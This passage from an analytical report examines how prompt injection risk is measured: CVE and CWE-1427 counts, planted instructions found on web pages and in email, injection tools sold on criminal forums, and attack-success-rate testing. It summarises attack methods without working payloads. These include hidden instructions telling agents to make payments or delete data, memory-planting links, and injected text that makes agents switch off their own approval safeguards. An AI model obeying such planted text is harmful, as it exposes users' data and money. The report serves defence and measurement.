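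The list of seven omitted even the four CVE records from 2023 and 2024 that the CWE entry cites as examples of prompt injection. CWE released the entry in November 2024, and evidently nobody had relabeled older records. Anyone who used the label to chart prompt injection over time would conclude that it hardly existed before 2025.

Some of these omissions are defensible because CWE's guidance suggests that indirect injection may need a different label. But more than half of the 28 records describe indirect injection, so many CNAs use this label for it anyway. Microsoft used the label in August 2026 for a flaw in Edge for iOS, but not for EchoLeak. A total based on the label therefore depends heavily on how each CNA applies it.

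This also makes the list's growth hard to interpret. The list grew from seven records in the spring to 32 in December, but the seven concerned only four companies' products, and by December at least twelve CNAs had used the label. VulnCheck alone assigned six of the 28 records. According to CWE data, it published 6,106 CVE records of all kinds in the 180 days to mid-October and 10,299 in the 180 days to early December. A CNA that increases its output this quickly can lengthen the list even if AI products are no more vulnerable than before.

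Counts of severe flaws also differ between sources. The unofficial *CWE-1427* page uses scores marked as AI-generated for five of its seven records, and all five are high or critical. CWE data has official scores for four of those five, three from CISA and one from the security company Tenable, and all four are medium.

### What counts as one flaw

A researcher can reword a working injection a thousand times, and whether the results count as one flaw or a thousand depends on the fix. When Microsoft blocks a route that data takes out of Copilot, every wording that relies on that route stops working, so it makes sense to count them as one flaw. If Microsoft retrained its email filter instead, the filter might catch 900 of the wordings and miss 100. Counting the remaining 100 as a second flaw would be odd, and counting each of them as a separate flaw would be even more so.

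The CVE Program's rule that independently fixable vulnerabilities get separate numbers works well for the first kind of fix. In practice, vendors still arrive at quite different totals for similar amounts of trouble:

| Case | What researchers or the vendor found | CVE records |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Three vulnerabilities that together allowed one theft | 1 |
| Eclipse Theia, a code editor | Two ways for a malicious project to put instructions in the agent's prompt | 2 |
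| Strands Agents Tools | Three tools in which a prompt could turn off a safeguard | 3 |

The same person found both Theia flaws, which had the same consequences, and version 1.71.0 fixed both. One attack used file names and the other used prompt templates stored in the project. Two records are correct if the developers had to change two pieces of code, but customers had only one update to install.

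Amazon fixed the three Strands tools in separate releases, so three records are useful to anyone deciding which version to install. But the three records reflect a single design mistake, which was to let the model control settings meant to restrain it.

Counts of CVE records also don't show how flaws combine. At the July 2026 CVE Program forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that weaknesses can become more serious in combination and that CVE records should describe such relationships better. In EchoLeak, for example, the weaknesses involving the link filter and the Teams service would each have looked minor alone.

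At the other extreme, treating a model's tendency to follow injected text as the only real flaw would give a total close to one, which is useless as a count. That tendency is a matter of degree, so the share of attacks that succeed describes it better than the number of flaws.

### From flaws to published records

Even with an agreed definition of a flaw, the number of published records depends on what happens to each flaw after it exists. Researchers have to find it, the vendor has to accept the report, and a CNA has to assign a number. A simple model multiplies these steps:

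Published records = flaws × share found × share accepted × share numbered

The table applies it to two imaginary products.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 40 | 100 |
| Share that researchers find | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Share of those that the vendor accepts | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share of those that get a CVE number | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Published records | 16.2 | 3 |
| Flaws left if the vendor fixes all it accepts | 22 | 90 |

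Product A has more than five times as many records as Product B, although B started with more than twice as many flaws and has four times as many left after the fixes. A buyer who chose the product with fewer records would choose the worse one.

The figures are invented, but real vendors differ at every step, from how much attention researchers give them to whether they accept reports and assign CVE numbers.

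The three shares are too uncertain to estimate the number of flaws by running the model backwards, which would mean dividing the number of records by the three shares. Suppose that B's three records are public and that each share could be half or double its value in the table. The number of flaws could then be anything from 12.5 to 800.

People who maintain vulnerability databases have long known about these problems. At the Black Hat conference in 2013, Steve Christey of MITRE and Brian Martin, who worked on a rival database, gave a talk called "Buying into the Bias". They described four sources of bias that also affect the AI totals: what researchers choose to study, what gets published, how databases divide findings into entries, and how people measure severity.

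In the TrendAI figures, the number of AI vulnerability records jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021. Girnus and colleagues trace the jump to Google's security audit of TensorFlow, its machine learning software, and call the increase artificial. Google's engineers found flaws that were already there, and fixing them would have made TensorFlow safer even as its vulnerability count rose.

Girnus and colleagues interpret the later growth differently, as a sign that attackers are paying more attention to AI. AI records rose 34.6% in 2025, almost twice as fast as CVE records overall. But a CVE record documents a flaw that somebody reported, usually a researcher or the vendor, and isn't evidence of attackers' interest. A better explanation, which the same report supports, is that researchers are paying more attention to AI. In 2025, the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin added a category for AI infrastructure,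 and the team expects more findings as a result, because findings usually surge when researchers turn to a new kind of product.

### Missing denominators

A vulnerability count also omits how much people use the product. Suppose two assistants each have one CVE record for an attack that works 2% of the time. The first reads 10 million messages from strangers a day and the second reads 10,000. If one message in a million carries the attack, the attack will succeed against the first assistant about once every five days and against the second about once in 14 years.

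The number of users would be a poor substitute for the number of messages. An assistant that drafts text from its user's notes may have millions of users and rarely read anything a stranger wrote, while a sales agent at one company may read hundreds of web forms a day. Vendors know how much outside content their products process, but the CVE record has no field for it.

Permissions matter as much. Two records on the CWE-1427 list show how different the stakes can be:

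- OpenHuman, a personal assistant, checked connected Gmail, Slack and Notion accounts in the background, every 20 minutes by default. According to vuln.today's CWE page, text in an incoming message could make it send email or disclose data without asking the user.
- nnU-Net is a program for analysing images. Its developers used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that people filed on GitHub, and a malicious report could make the agent comment on or relabel that report. The record in CWE data lists every nnU-Net version before 2.4.1 as affected, but people who had only installed the program were probably never at risk.

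Each adds one to the total. A company that used nnU-Net might even have spent time on an update that made no difference to its security.

Percentages can also be reported with the wrong denominator. TrendAI found 1,593 AI records with high or critical scores, which is 48.9% of scored AI records and 26.2% of all AI records. In one passage, Girnus and colleagues mistakenly give 26.2% as the share of scored records. They also describe severe AI vulnerabilities as accelerating because the count rose from 484 in 2024 to 641 in 2025. The count rose only because the total number of AI records grew, since severe vulnerabilities made up about 30% of the total in both years.

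The TrendAI ranking of flaw types has a similar weakness, because only 664 of the 6,086 records had CWE data to rank. Cross-site scripting comes first, and prompt injection is not in the top ten. By the end of 2025, CNAs had used CWE-1427, the category for prompt injection, in about six published records, so prompt injection could not have reached the top ten however common it was.

### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

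If a vendor fixes flaws between two teams' searches, the overlap between their findings doesn't indicate how many flaws remain. The vendor could avoid this by giving both teams the same version of the product at the same time and fixing nothing until both have finished.

Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, including five that the first team also found. The first team has found a third of the second team's flaws. If it has also found a third of all the flaws, the total is 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60. Together the teams have found 30 different flaws, so another 30 would remain undiscovered.

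Even if every assumption holds, chance affects numbers this small so much that the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to about 80. For prompt injection, the assumptions are also doubtful.

The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. A product might have 20 obvious flaws and 80 obscure ones. If each team has a 70% chance of finding any obvious flaw and a 5% chance of finding any obscure one, then on average each will find 18 flaws, and they will have ten in common. The estimate is 18 × 18 ÷ 10, or about 32, less than a third of the true total of 100. Prompt injection researchers all know to try hidden text and image links, so their findings probably overlap in this way.

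The method also requires the teams to agree on which findings are the same. Two injections that use different wording and enter through different files, but leak data through the same image link, could count as one flaw or two. In the first example, the estimate would rise from 60 to 150 if a strict judge accepted only two of the five shared findings as matches, and fall to 30 if a lenient judge counted ten.

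AI tools make independence harder to achieve. If both teams use the same model to search for flaws, they will tend to find and miss the same ones, and the estimate will be too low. There is some evidence that this overlap is growing. At the CVE Program forum, Ken Williams of Broadcom said that organisations may find a vulnerability and then receive a report of it from outsiders months later. A vendor could use such duplicates to estimate how many flaws remain, but only if it recorded when each party found the flaw and which tools they used.

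### What AI-assisted discovery does to the totals

AI tools have made it much easier to look for vulnerabilities in all kinds of software. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program forum on the subject in July 2026. Some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. They also complained of duplicates, false findings and long, polished reports of problems that turned out not to be vulnerabilities. The organisers treated their poll as a trial run, and people struggling with extra work may have been more likely to attend, so the answers are a poor guide to the average organisation.

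HackerOne's experience was better. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in McKinsey's interview *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* that reports had risen 76% in a year, while the share that proved valid held steady. The forum's summary suggests that the two accounts may differ because organisations with stronger filters get better reports than those that accept submissions from anyone.

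Published records have not grown nearly as fast as these reports. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fitted a statistical model to the number of CVE records published each month since 2017 to find when the growth rate changed. Growth sped up in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The company also found a measurable acceleration in the last 18 months at only 24 of the 100 CNAs that publish the most. Others had held steady or slowed. VulnCheck had been accelerating since it began publishing, so Empirical Security does not attribute that growth to a flood of AI reports.

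This is because people still have to decide whether a finding is a vulnerability, check it and write the record. In the model, AI raises the share of flaws found, but the share numbered can fall if CNAs cannot keep up. Suppose AI tools raised the share found in Product B from 0.2 to 0.8, while the share numbered fell from 0.3 to 0.1 because the CNA was overworked. Researchers would find four times as many flaws, but the number of records would rise only from three to four. If the CNA later cleared its backlog, the number of records would jump that year even though the product had not changed.

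Fixing flaws also takes time. According to HackerOne (2026), the number of valid reports awaiting a fix rose by 131% from 2024 to 2026, even though companies resolved critical findings much faster than before.

At the forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security gave a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". He argued that the CVE Program exists to name vulnerabilities, and that its list is growing partly because more organisations report flaws that would once have gone undocumented. He wanted companies to judge progress by exploitation and repairs instead of totals. This is a sound reading of the CVE list, but it does not show that AI products are safe, because a rising count could reflect better reporting, worse products or both.

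AI may also make the labels less reliable. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University told the CVE Program forum that language models are better at detecting vulnerable code than at choosing the right CWE entry, and often pick the right family but the wrong entry within it. CWE-1427 belongs to the command injection family, so it is easy to miss or misapply. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that AI-assisted reports can exaggerate severity, particularly when the model produces a score without working through each metric.

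The pilot for frontier AI companies could also change the totals. The CVE Program requires participants to check for duplicates, and lets them publish a record for a supplier that is not a CNA if no other CNA has done so within 72 hours. It recommends looking first at important and widely used software, and at products whose suppliers are unresponsive or have no CNA of their own. Small suppliers that had few records may suddenly have many because participants have started examining their products.

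Participants should also give a CVE number to every eligible vulnerability they disclose publicly, however minor, which would raise the total and lower the average severity. But they should not assign a number if an attack works only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. Most of the flaws they find will probably be ordinary coding mistakes, so prompt injection could become a smaller share of the CVE list even if it became more common.

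### What counts are good for

Counts are a reasonable measure of reporting capacity. CWE-1427 has spread from a few CNAs to at least twelve, which means more organisations can recognise a prompt injection and are willing to publish it.

Counts can also reveal new kinds of flaw. The TrendAI count of vulnerabilities in MCP servers rose from zero in 2024 to 95 in 2025. The exact figure may be wrong, but so large a rise shows that a new kind of product had arrived and researchers were finding flaws in it. Girnus and colleagues found that more than 60% of the MCP flaws involved injecting commands or code, so developers know what to check first.

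Reading the records is more informative than counting them. In four of the 28 records on the CWE-1427 list, injected text could make the model switch off a safeguard because the program let the model supply the setting that controlled it. Three of these vulnerabilities are in Strands Agents Tools, and the fourth is in MoviePilot, a media program whose agent could mark its own dangerous commands as confirmed. Developers can prevent this by keeping approval settings where the model cannot change them.

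The records also help customers patch software they install themselves. The record for the Strands environment tool in CWE data includes instructions to install version 0.8.6 and replace any credentials the agent could have exposed. That advice is useful to an affected company regardless of how many records the list contains.

A count can measure progress if the effort behind it stays the same. A company could hire equally skilled testers for the same number of days each year, give them the same access to its assistant, and use the same rule for what counts as one flaw. A fall from 12 findings to four would then be some evidence of improvement, provided the testers' methods had kept up with attackers' methods.

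## Evidence of real attacks

Evidence of real attacks comes from companies that search web pages and email for planted instructions, and from investigations of thefts and other losses. Even a careful count of vulnerabilities shows only which attacks are possible. Planted text on a web page is weak evidence, because it proves only that somebody wrote it. If a vendor sees the text reach a product, the attacker has a way to deliver instructions to it, but the model may have ignored them. A loss that investigators can trace to an injection is much stronger evidence, but such cases are much harder to find.

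### Planted text on the web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Most are static pages such as blogs, forums and comment sections. The archive excludes sites that require a login or disallow crawling, so it contains little social media.

Many pages that contain injection phrases are harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote these phrases. Google therefore narrowed its results in three steps. It first searched for common wording, such as phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions. It then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each passage and whether the text looked out of place on the page. Finally, people reviewed the results. This process removes many false alarms but misses attacks with unusual wording. The phrase search would probably have missed the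 EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI.

Much of what remained was not hostile. Site owners told AI readers to change their tone as a joke, to add context to a summary, to recommend the owner's business or to go away. One site contained text meant to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and its example is a site owner's experiment. Other pages contained instructions for assistants to delete the files on the user's computer, which Google thought were unlikely to work. Google did not find significant use of the data theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

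Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It takes this as a sign of growing interest in such attacks, but it does not give the number of pages. The increase could be from 25 pages to 33, which could easily be chance, or from 25,000 to 33,000. Even 33,000 pages would be only about one in 75,000 if the archive held 2.5 billion.

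The archive's size also varies from month to month, and Google does not say whether the 32% accounts for that. If one copy held 2.3 billion pages and a later one held 3 billion, the number of malicious pages would rise by 30% even if their share of the web stayed the same. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers Google's study and a similar one by the security company Forcepoint. It describes the web as slowly filling with traps for AI agents, but Google's percentage cannot support that description without a count of malicious pages.

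A malicious page also does harm only if an AI product reads it, tries to follow its instructions and is able to carry them out. Suppose a page contains instructions to make a payment, and agents open it 10,000 times. If the model obeys 2% of the time and 5% of the agents can make payments, the page would lead to about ten payments. Google did not measure visits to these pages or how AI products responded to them.

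Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, looked for planted instructions in its monitoring data and described twelve cases in March 2026. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe. Another 14.2% of the instructions were meant to destroy data, and 9.5% to get harmful content past an AI moderator. Unit 42 did not publish the totals behind these percentages.

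Unit 42 rated the severity of each case by what the injection's author wanted, because defenders have little visibility into which injections succeed. A hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even though most assistants that read the page would have no database to delete. Unit 42 rated two other sites high for telling agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, but does not report that anyone paid.

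The clearest case of criminal use was a scam page selling "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the page as an advertisement. In a heading, Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but it says in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use. The page is good evidence only that a scammer thought the method worth trying.

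Other attackers have worked to bring agents to their pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. The attackers hid instructions in their pages and raised the sites' search rankings, which made agents more likely to find them. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Given this much preparation, the campaigns were probably not jokes or experiments.

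### Attempts in email

Some of the best evidence of deliberate use comes from marketing departments. In a February report, Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to change what an assistant remembered. The links were behind buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. CoSnitch could plant lasting memories in a similar way, but it came from security researchers rather than companies promoting themselves.

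All 31 were real businesses rather than criminals, and one sold security products. The makers of free software for building the buttons advertised it as a way to appear more often in AI answers.

These links had reached people's inboxes, which makes them stronger evidence than text on a page that assistants may never open. But Microsoft counted distinct prompts, not clicks or altered memories. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Some users may have received biased recommendations on health or money, but the study cannot show how many.

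Criminals also hide text in phishing emails to make AI filters judge them harmless. In 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime described one such email containing text from an Adidas newsletter and another containing a scene from a romance novel. Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that such attempts make up almost all the prompt injection Sublime sees. Bertiger and Wescott put the familiar kind, which tells a model to ignore its instructions, at less than 1%, but they do not give a total.

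However, a newsletter or a love scene contains no instructions, so these messages are closer to the old spam trick of padding a message with innocent words. A company that counts them as prompt injection will report many cases, even if hardly anyone is trying to take over an assistant.

Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen such cases in one week, adding, "We did not see it work." This is somewhat reassuring, but a filter's maker mostly counts the messages the filter catches. Any message that fooled the filter would have reached the recipient, and the maker might never have counted it.

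Microsoft's data contained an even larger false signal in February 2026. The company had built a detector for emails containing the invisible Unicode characters that attackers can use to hide instructions (Microsoft, 2026). The first version also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After Microsoft excluded these emojis, most of the remaining hits were harmless messages from security systems, mailbox providers and researchers.

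The improved detector flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. When Microsoft's researchers read a sample, they found ordinary phishing about business loans. The senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognise those words. None of the sampled messages contained hidden instructions for an AI. The daily totals alone would have looked like a sixtyfold increase in prompt injection overnight.

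### Tools for sale

Criminals have begun to sell software for creating prompt injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, reports advertisements on closed forums for tools that hide instructions in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Calendar invitations suit these attacks because some calendars add them automatically, and an assistant may summarise them before the user accepts.

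Proofpoint calls the tools experimental. One test PDF told an AI to send every spreadsheet to an outside address, but the sellers had put the text in a part of the file that an assistant might not read. Later trade press coverage relies on the same research. Underhill (2026) notes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that Proofpoint had not established that attackers were using the techniques widely. Security specialist Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that he had seen experiments and tools for sale, but no evidence of routine, large-scale attacks by email.

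An advertisement for a tool shows that the seller expects customers, but not that anyone has bought the tool or that it works on a current product. Criminal sellers exaggerate, as other sellers do, and their buyers cannot easily get a refund.

### Exploited flaws in AI products

CVE records offer another way to look for attacks, since several organisations track which vulnerabilities attackers use. Expel, a security company, tracks more than 1,250 CVE records from about 50 AI vendors and reports evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them.

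Expel's definition of exploit evidence is much broader than real attacks. It includes news of exploitation and entries in the KEV catalogue, but also published demonstrations and EPSS scores. A demonstration shows only that an attack can work, and an EPSS score is only a forecast of exploitation. One of the Claude flaws that Expel lists as having exploit evidence has an EPSS score below 1%.

The published percentage does not match the headline total either. Expel lists 33 flaws with evidence, which is 2.6% of 1,250. All 33 are in ten products with 770 records between them, and 33 is 4.3% of 770, so the published percentage was probably calculated from those ten products. The count of 33 may also be wrong. Nine of the ten products have exactly three flaws with evidence, and Expel profiles a "top three" for each of the nine. It may have decided how many flaws to describe and then treated those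 as the only ones with evidence.

Expel also sells security services. A finding that only a few flaws deserve urgent attention supports its business of picking them out for customers.

The KEV catalogue is a stricter test because it only lists vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks. Expel found eleven AI-related entries in it up to 19 August 2026. If all eleven are among Expel's 1,250 records, about 0.9% of those records have confirmed exploitation.

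| Product | Entries | Types of flaw that Expel gives |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow, for building AI workflows | 6 | Missing authentication, code injection, failure to check where a request came from, authorisation bypass, reliance on untrusted code, remote code execution |
| LiteLLM, a gateway to AI models | 2 | SQL injection, command injection |
| Trivy, a security scanner | 1 | Malicious code embedded in the program |
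| Ray, for running machine learning jobs | 1 | None given |
| MLflow, for tracking machine learning projects | 1 | None given |

None of the nine flaws with a stated type is a prompt injection. Attackers do target AI software, but through mistakes that any web program could contain. Several of the Langflow flaws let an attacker run code because the program did not check who sent the request. CISA added more entries on 2 September, including another flaw in LiteLLM, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

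Similarly, CWE data show that CISA labeled exploitation as "none" for recent prompt injection flaws in GitLab and in Context7, which supplies documentation to coding agents. But CISA often assigns this label very early, as it did with EchoLeak. For the Python tool in Strands Agents Tools, it recorded "none" 14 minutes after Amazon published the record. The label is more informative for Context7, because that flaw had been public for more than five months when CISA assessed it.

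The KEV catalogue is also a poor source of evidence on attacks against hosted assistants. Organisations use it to decide what to patch, so CISA has little reason to list a flaw that the vendor has already fixed for everyone. ForcedLeak and SalesBleed could not be listed because they have no reported CVE numbers.

*AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of how often attackers exploit flaws that AI helped to find. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws from the first half of 2026, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. The flaws can be in any kind of software, so this figure does not measure attacks on AI products, though people may confuse it with Expel's percentage. It will probably rise, because VulnCheck found a median of 80 days between disclosure and the first confirmed attack, and many flaws from late spring had not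 had time to show up as exploited.

### Confirmed victims

To confirm that a prompt injection caused a loss, investigators have to find the planted text, show that the product read and followed it, and connect the product's action to the damage. The field cases described so far don't meet all three conditions. The scam advertisement contained planted text, but it is not known to have been approved. The promotional links also contained planted text and had a way to reach users, but no effect on anyone's decisions has been measured.

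Prompt injection had only a handful of documented victims by May 2026, according to Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026). Darktrace sells email security, so it would have a commercial reason to mention more victims if it knew of them.

Public incident databases can make the number of real attacks look larger if they include researchers' demonstrations. The OECD's database, for example, includes the Agentforce and Copilot Studio leaks, which researchers demonstrated. If demonstrations counted as attacks, almost every case in the disclosure record would be an incident.

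### Why successful attacks are hard to see

In an attack like EchoLeak, the assistant uses the employee's own account and opens files the employee is allowed to open. The attack therefore leaves no malicious program on a computer and no login from an unfamiliar place, which are common signs of an ordinary break-in.

Logs can even attribute an attack to the wrong person. In October 2026, GitLab disclosed a flaw (CVE-2026-96893) that let one user insert text into an AI agent's instructions. The agent could then run commands that GitLab attributed to other users.

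Antivirus software does little to detect injections, because they are just text. When Proofpoint's researchers checked the test PDF in VirusTotal, which runs files through many security scanners, none flagged it. Attackers can also remove the text afterwards. One calendar invitation from the criminal tools contained instructions for the assistant to upload data and then delete the prompt.

Companies that do suspect an attack may lack the records to investigate it. In June 2026, Microsoft published a guide to investigating incidents involving its AI products. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that defenders had lacked the tools to reconstruct what an assistant did, which data it used and what it wrote. The relevant records were spread across three Microsoft security products, none of which showed a whole AI session.

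Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026) announced that Defender for Office 365 would detect and block prompt injection in email by default from early July 2026, for customers on certain plans. A rise in detections after that date could come from the new protection rather than from more attacks.

Some victims never realise they were attacked. If an assistant recommends a supplier because someone clicked a button weeks earlier, the buyer has no reason to connect the recommendation to the click. The company may overpay for years and blame its own judgement.

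### Rare or unseen?

The small number of confirmed cases could mean that attacks are rare or that people rarely notice them. Five confirmed successful attacks would mean about ten in total if investigators discover half of all successful attacks, or about 500 if they discover one in a hundred. None of these studies measures the share that investigators discover.

One argument that real prompt injection attacks are rare is that criminals gain little from them. Proofpoint suggests that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Those who do attack AI software can exploit a missing login check, which is far more reliable than prompt injection. Google and Unit 42 also searched for planted text, a method that doesn't depend on victims noticing an attack, and found only a few serious attempts among the jokes and experiments. They should have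 found more if criminals were using injections on a large scale.

Large-scale theft would also be hard to hide completely. Victims notice missing money and extortion demands even if they never learn how the attacker got in. If an attacker stole from thousands of companies through one assistant, many companies using that product would have unexplained losses, and someone would probably investigate.

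These arguments are much weaker for a small, targeted attack. An email to one executive will never appear in Common Crawl, and careful wording can get it past a phrase search. A spy could have used EchoLeak to read a company's plans, for example, and would have had no reason to demand a ransom or offer the data for sale.

Prompt injection for profit was therefore probably uncommon up to mid-2026, but the evidence does not rule out that quiet, targeted theft was common. Google and Proofpoint both expect more attacks. Google expects them because agents can now carry out harmful actions more reliably, which makes them better targets, and because attackers are using AI to cut their costs.

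Vendors of hosted assistants could reduce the uncertainty. After fixing a flaw, a vendor knows what the attack looks like and can search its stored logs for earlier uses of the same route. If it published how many months of logs it searched and what it found, even if it found nothing, outsiders could judge much better which of the two explanations is right.

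## Measuring resistance by testing

Vendors and researchers can also attack a system under controlled conditions and count how often they succeed. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It provides the probability that CVSS leaves out, and it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a real attack. But it applies only to the conditions of the test, and the same model can score zero in one test and well over 50% in another.

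### What a success rate counts

Suppose a tester fills a mailbox with invented messages, hides an instruction to forward a payroll file in one of them, and asks an assistant to summarise the mail. If the assistant forwards the file in 20 of 1,000 attempts, the success rate is 2%. To interpret that figure, a reader needs to know the task, the attacker's goal, the number of attempts and how the tester judged success. If the tester had also counted any summary that mentioned the file as a success, the rate might have been 10%.

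The scoring that Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* shows how much these choices matter. They used direct injection to try to extract three secrets from a chatbot's system prompt. A response scored 0.30 for each secret it revealed, 0.10 for the chatbot's persona name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the prompt. Any score above zero counted as a leak.

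In one experiment, Deep and colleagues combined every defence except an output filter and recorded 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks. The highest score was 0.10, so none of the leaks revealed a secret. The success rate was therefore 0.5% if the goal was any leak and zero if the goal was a secret. The researchers sent the attacks in rounds of ten, and elsewhere they report the share of rounds with a leak. Counted that way, the 23 leaks could give a rate as high as 4.6%.

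The choice of judge can also decide the result. In the study, only the configurations with an output filter never leaked. Both the filter and the judge were ordinary code. The filter blocked any response containing passages from the system prompt, and the judge looked for the exact secrets and exact runs of words, so the filter removed almost exactly what the judge counted. A response that disguised a secret, such as by spelling it backwards, could have passed the filter and still scored zero.

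This makes the headline result, no leaks in 15,000 attacks, weaker than it looks. The number of attacks is also unclear, because the paper describes six runs of 5,000, or 30,000 in total. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. The paper's main recommendation, to enforce security in ordinary code where possible, is still sound, and the EchoLeak fix supports it.

In competitions, the measured success rate can also depend on which attempts people choose to submit. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit it for judging. If someone made 100 attempts, submitted the two that looked promising and had one confirmed, their success rate would be 1% per attempt but 50%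 per submission.

The organisers removed duplicates by comparing a short code computed from each attack's text. This catches exact copies, but adding a comma changes the code, so nearly identical attacks would still count separately.

### One attempt or many

If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

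1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) counts an attacker as successful if at least one attack works. That is the right standard for a theft that needs only one email to get through. If a defence cut the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker would have to send ten times as many emails for the same chance of success, but the extra emails would cost very little.

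But attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document that gives the model's test results. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts, and success within 200 would have been practically certain.

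The likely reason is that the attack's success rate differs between scenarios. An average success rate of 1% could mean that the attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt in every scenario, in which case 100 attempts would break about 63% of them. It could also mean that the attack always succeeds in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others. In that case, 100 attempts would break only 1% of the scenarios, and further attempts would not break any more.

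An attacker who learns from failure has the opposite effect, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Deep and colleagues saw this in long runs against single defences. The attacker's score stayed close to zero for dozens or hundreds of rounds, then jumped to 0.9 or higher in a single round. A success rate estimated from the early rounds would have been far too low.

A report of zero successful attacks should also state the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. If none of 200 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). If the attempts were similar to one another, the true rate could be even higher.

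### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

Many researchers test defences with a fixed list of attacks. AgentDojo, for example, is a set of tasks for AI agents with built-in injections. A fixed list is easy to rerun and tests every defence in the same way. An adaptive attacker instead studies how a particular defence responds and keeps revising the attack.

Testing with a fixed list of attacks can give completely different results from testing with adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, and none withstood strong adaptive attacks. In a separate comparison, human testers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed attack succeeded in none. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two methods on AgentDojo. Few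 of the built-in attacks succeeded against the best-scoring defences, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. A company that chose a defence by its score on the fixed list could therefore end up with one that fails against half of adaptive attacks.

One cause is that a defence can learn to resist the listed attacks without learning to resist prompt injection in general. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google warns that a model trained on known, hand-written attacks may not resist new ones, even in the same scenario. Developers have been slow to test for this. *A Critical Evaluation* cites four defences whose developers published them without any adaptive test.

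Attackers cannot watch a victim's assistant respond, but anyone can buy a subscription to a commercial product and practise on their own account. Aim's researchers studied Copilot for about three months before they had EchoLeak. The objection that real attackers can't see responses is stronger for an agent that a bank has built for its own staff, since outsiders have nothing to practise on.

Attackers described as "adaptive" also vary widely in strength. Deep and colleagues ran an automated attacker against five individual defences that relied at least partly on a model. The table shows how long each defence lasted before the attacker scored at least 0.9.

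| Defence | Rounds (ten attacks each) |
|---|---|
| Screening the input | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking system instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |

None of the five defences had reached that score after 25 rounds. A tester who stopped there would have reported partial leaks and could not have known that one defence would last seven times as long as another. The results also come from one long run per defence, so a second run might change the order.

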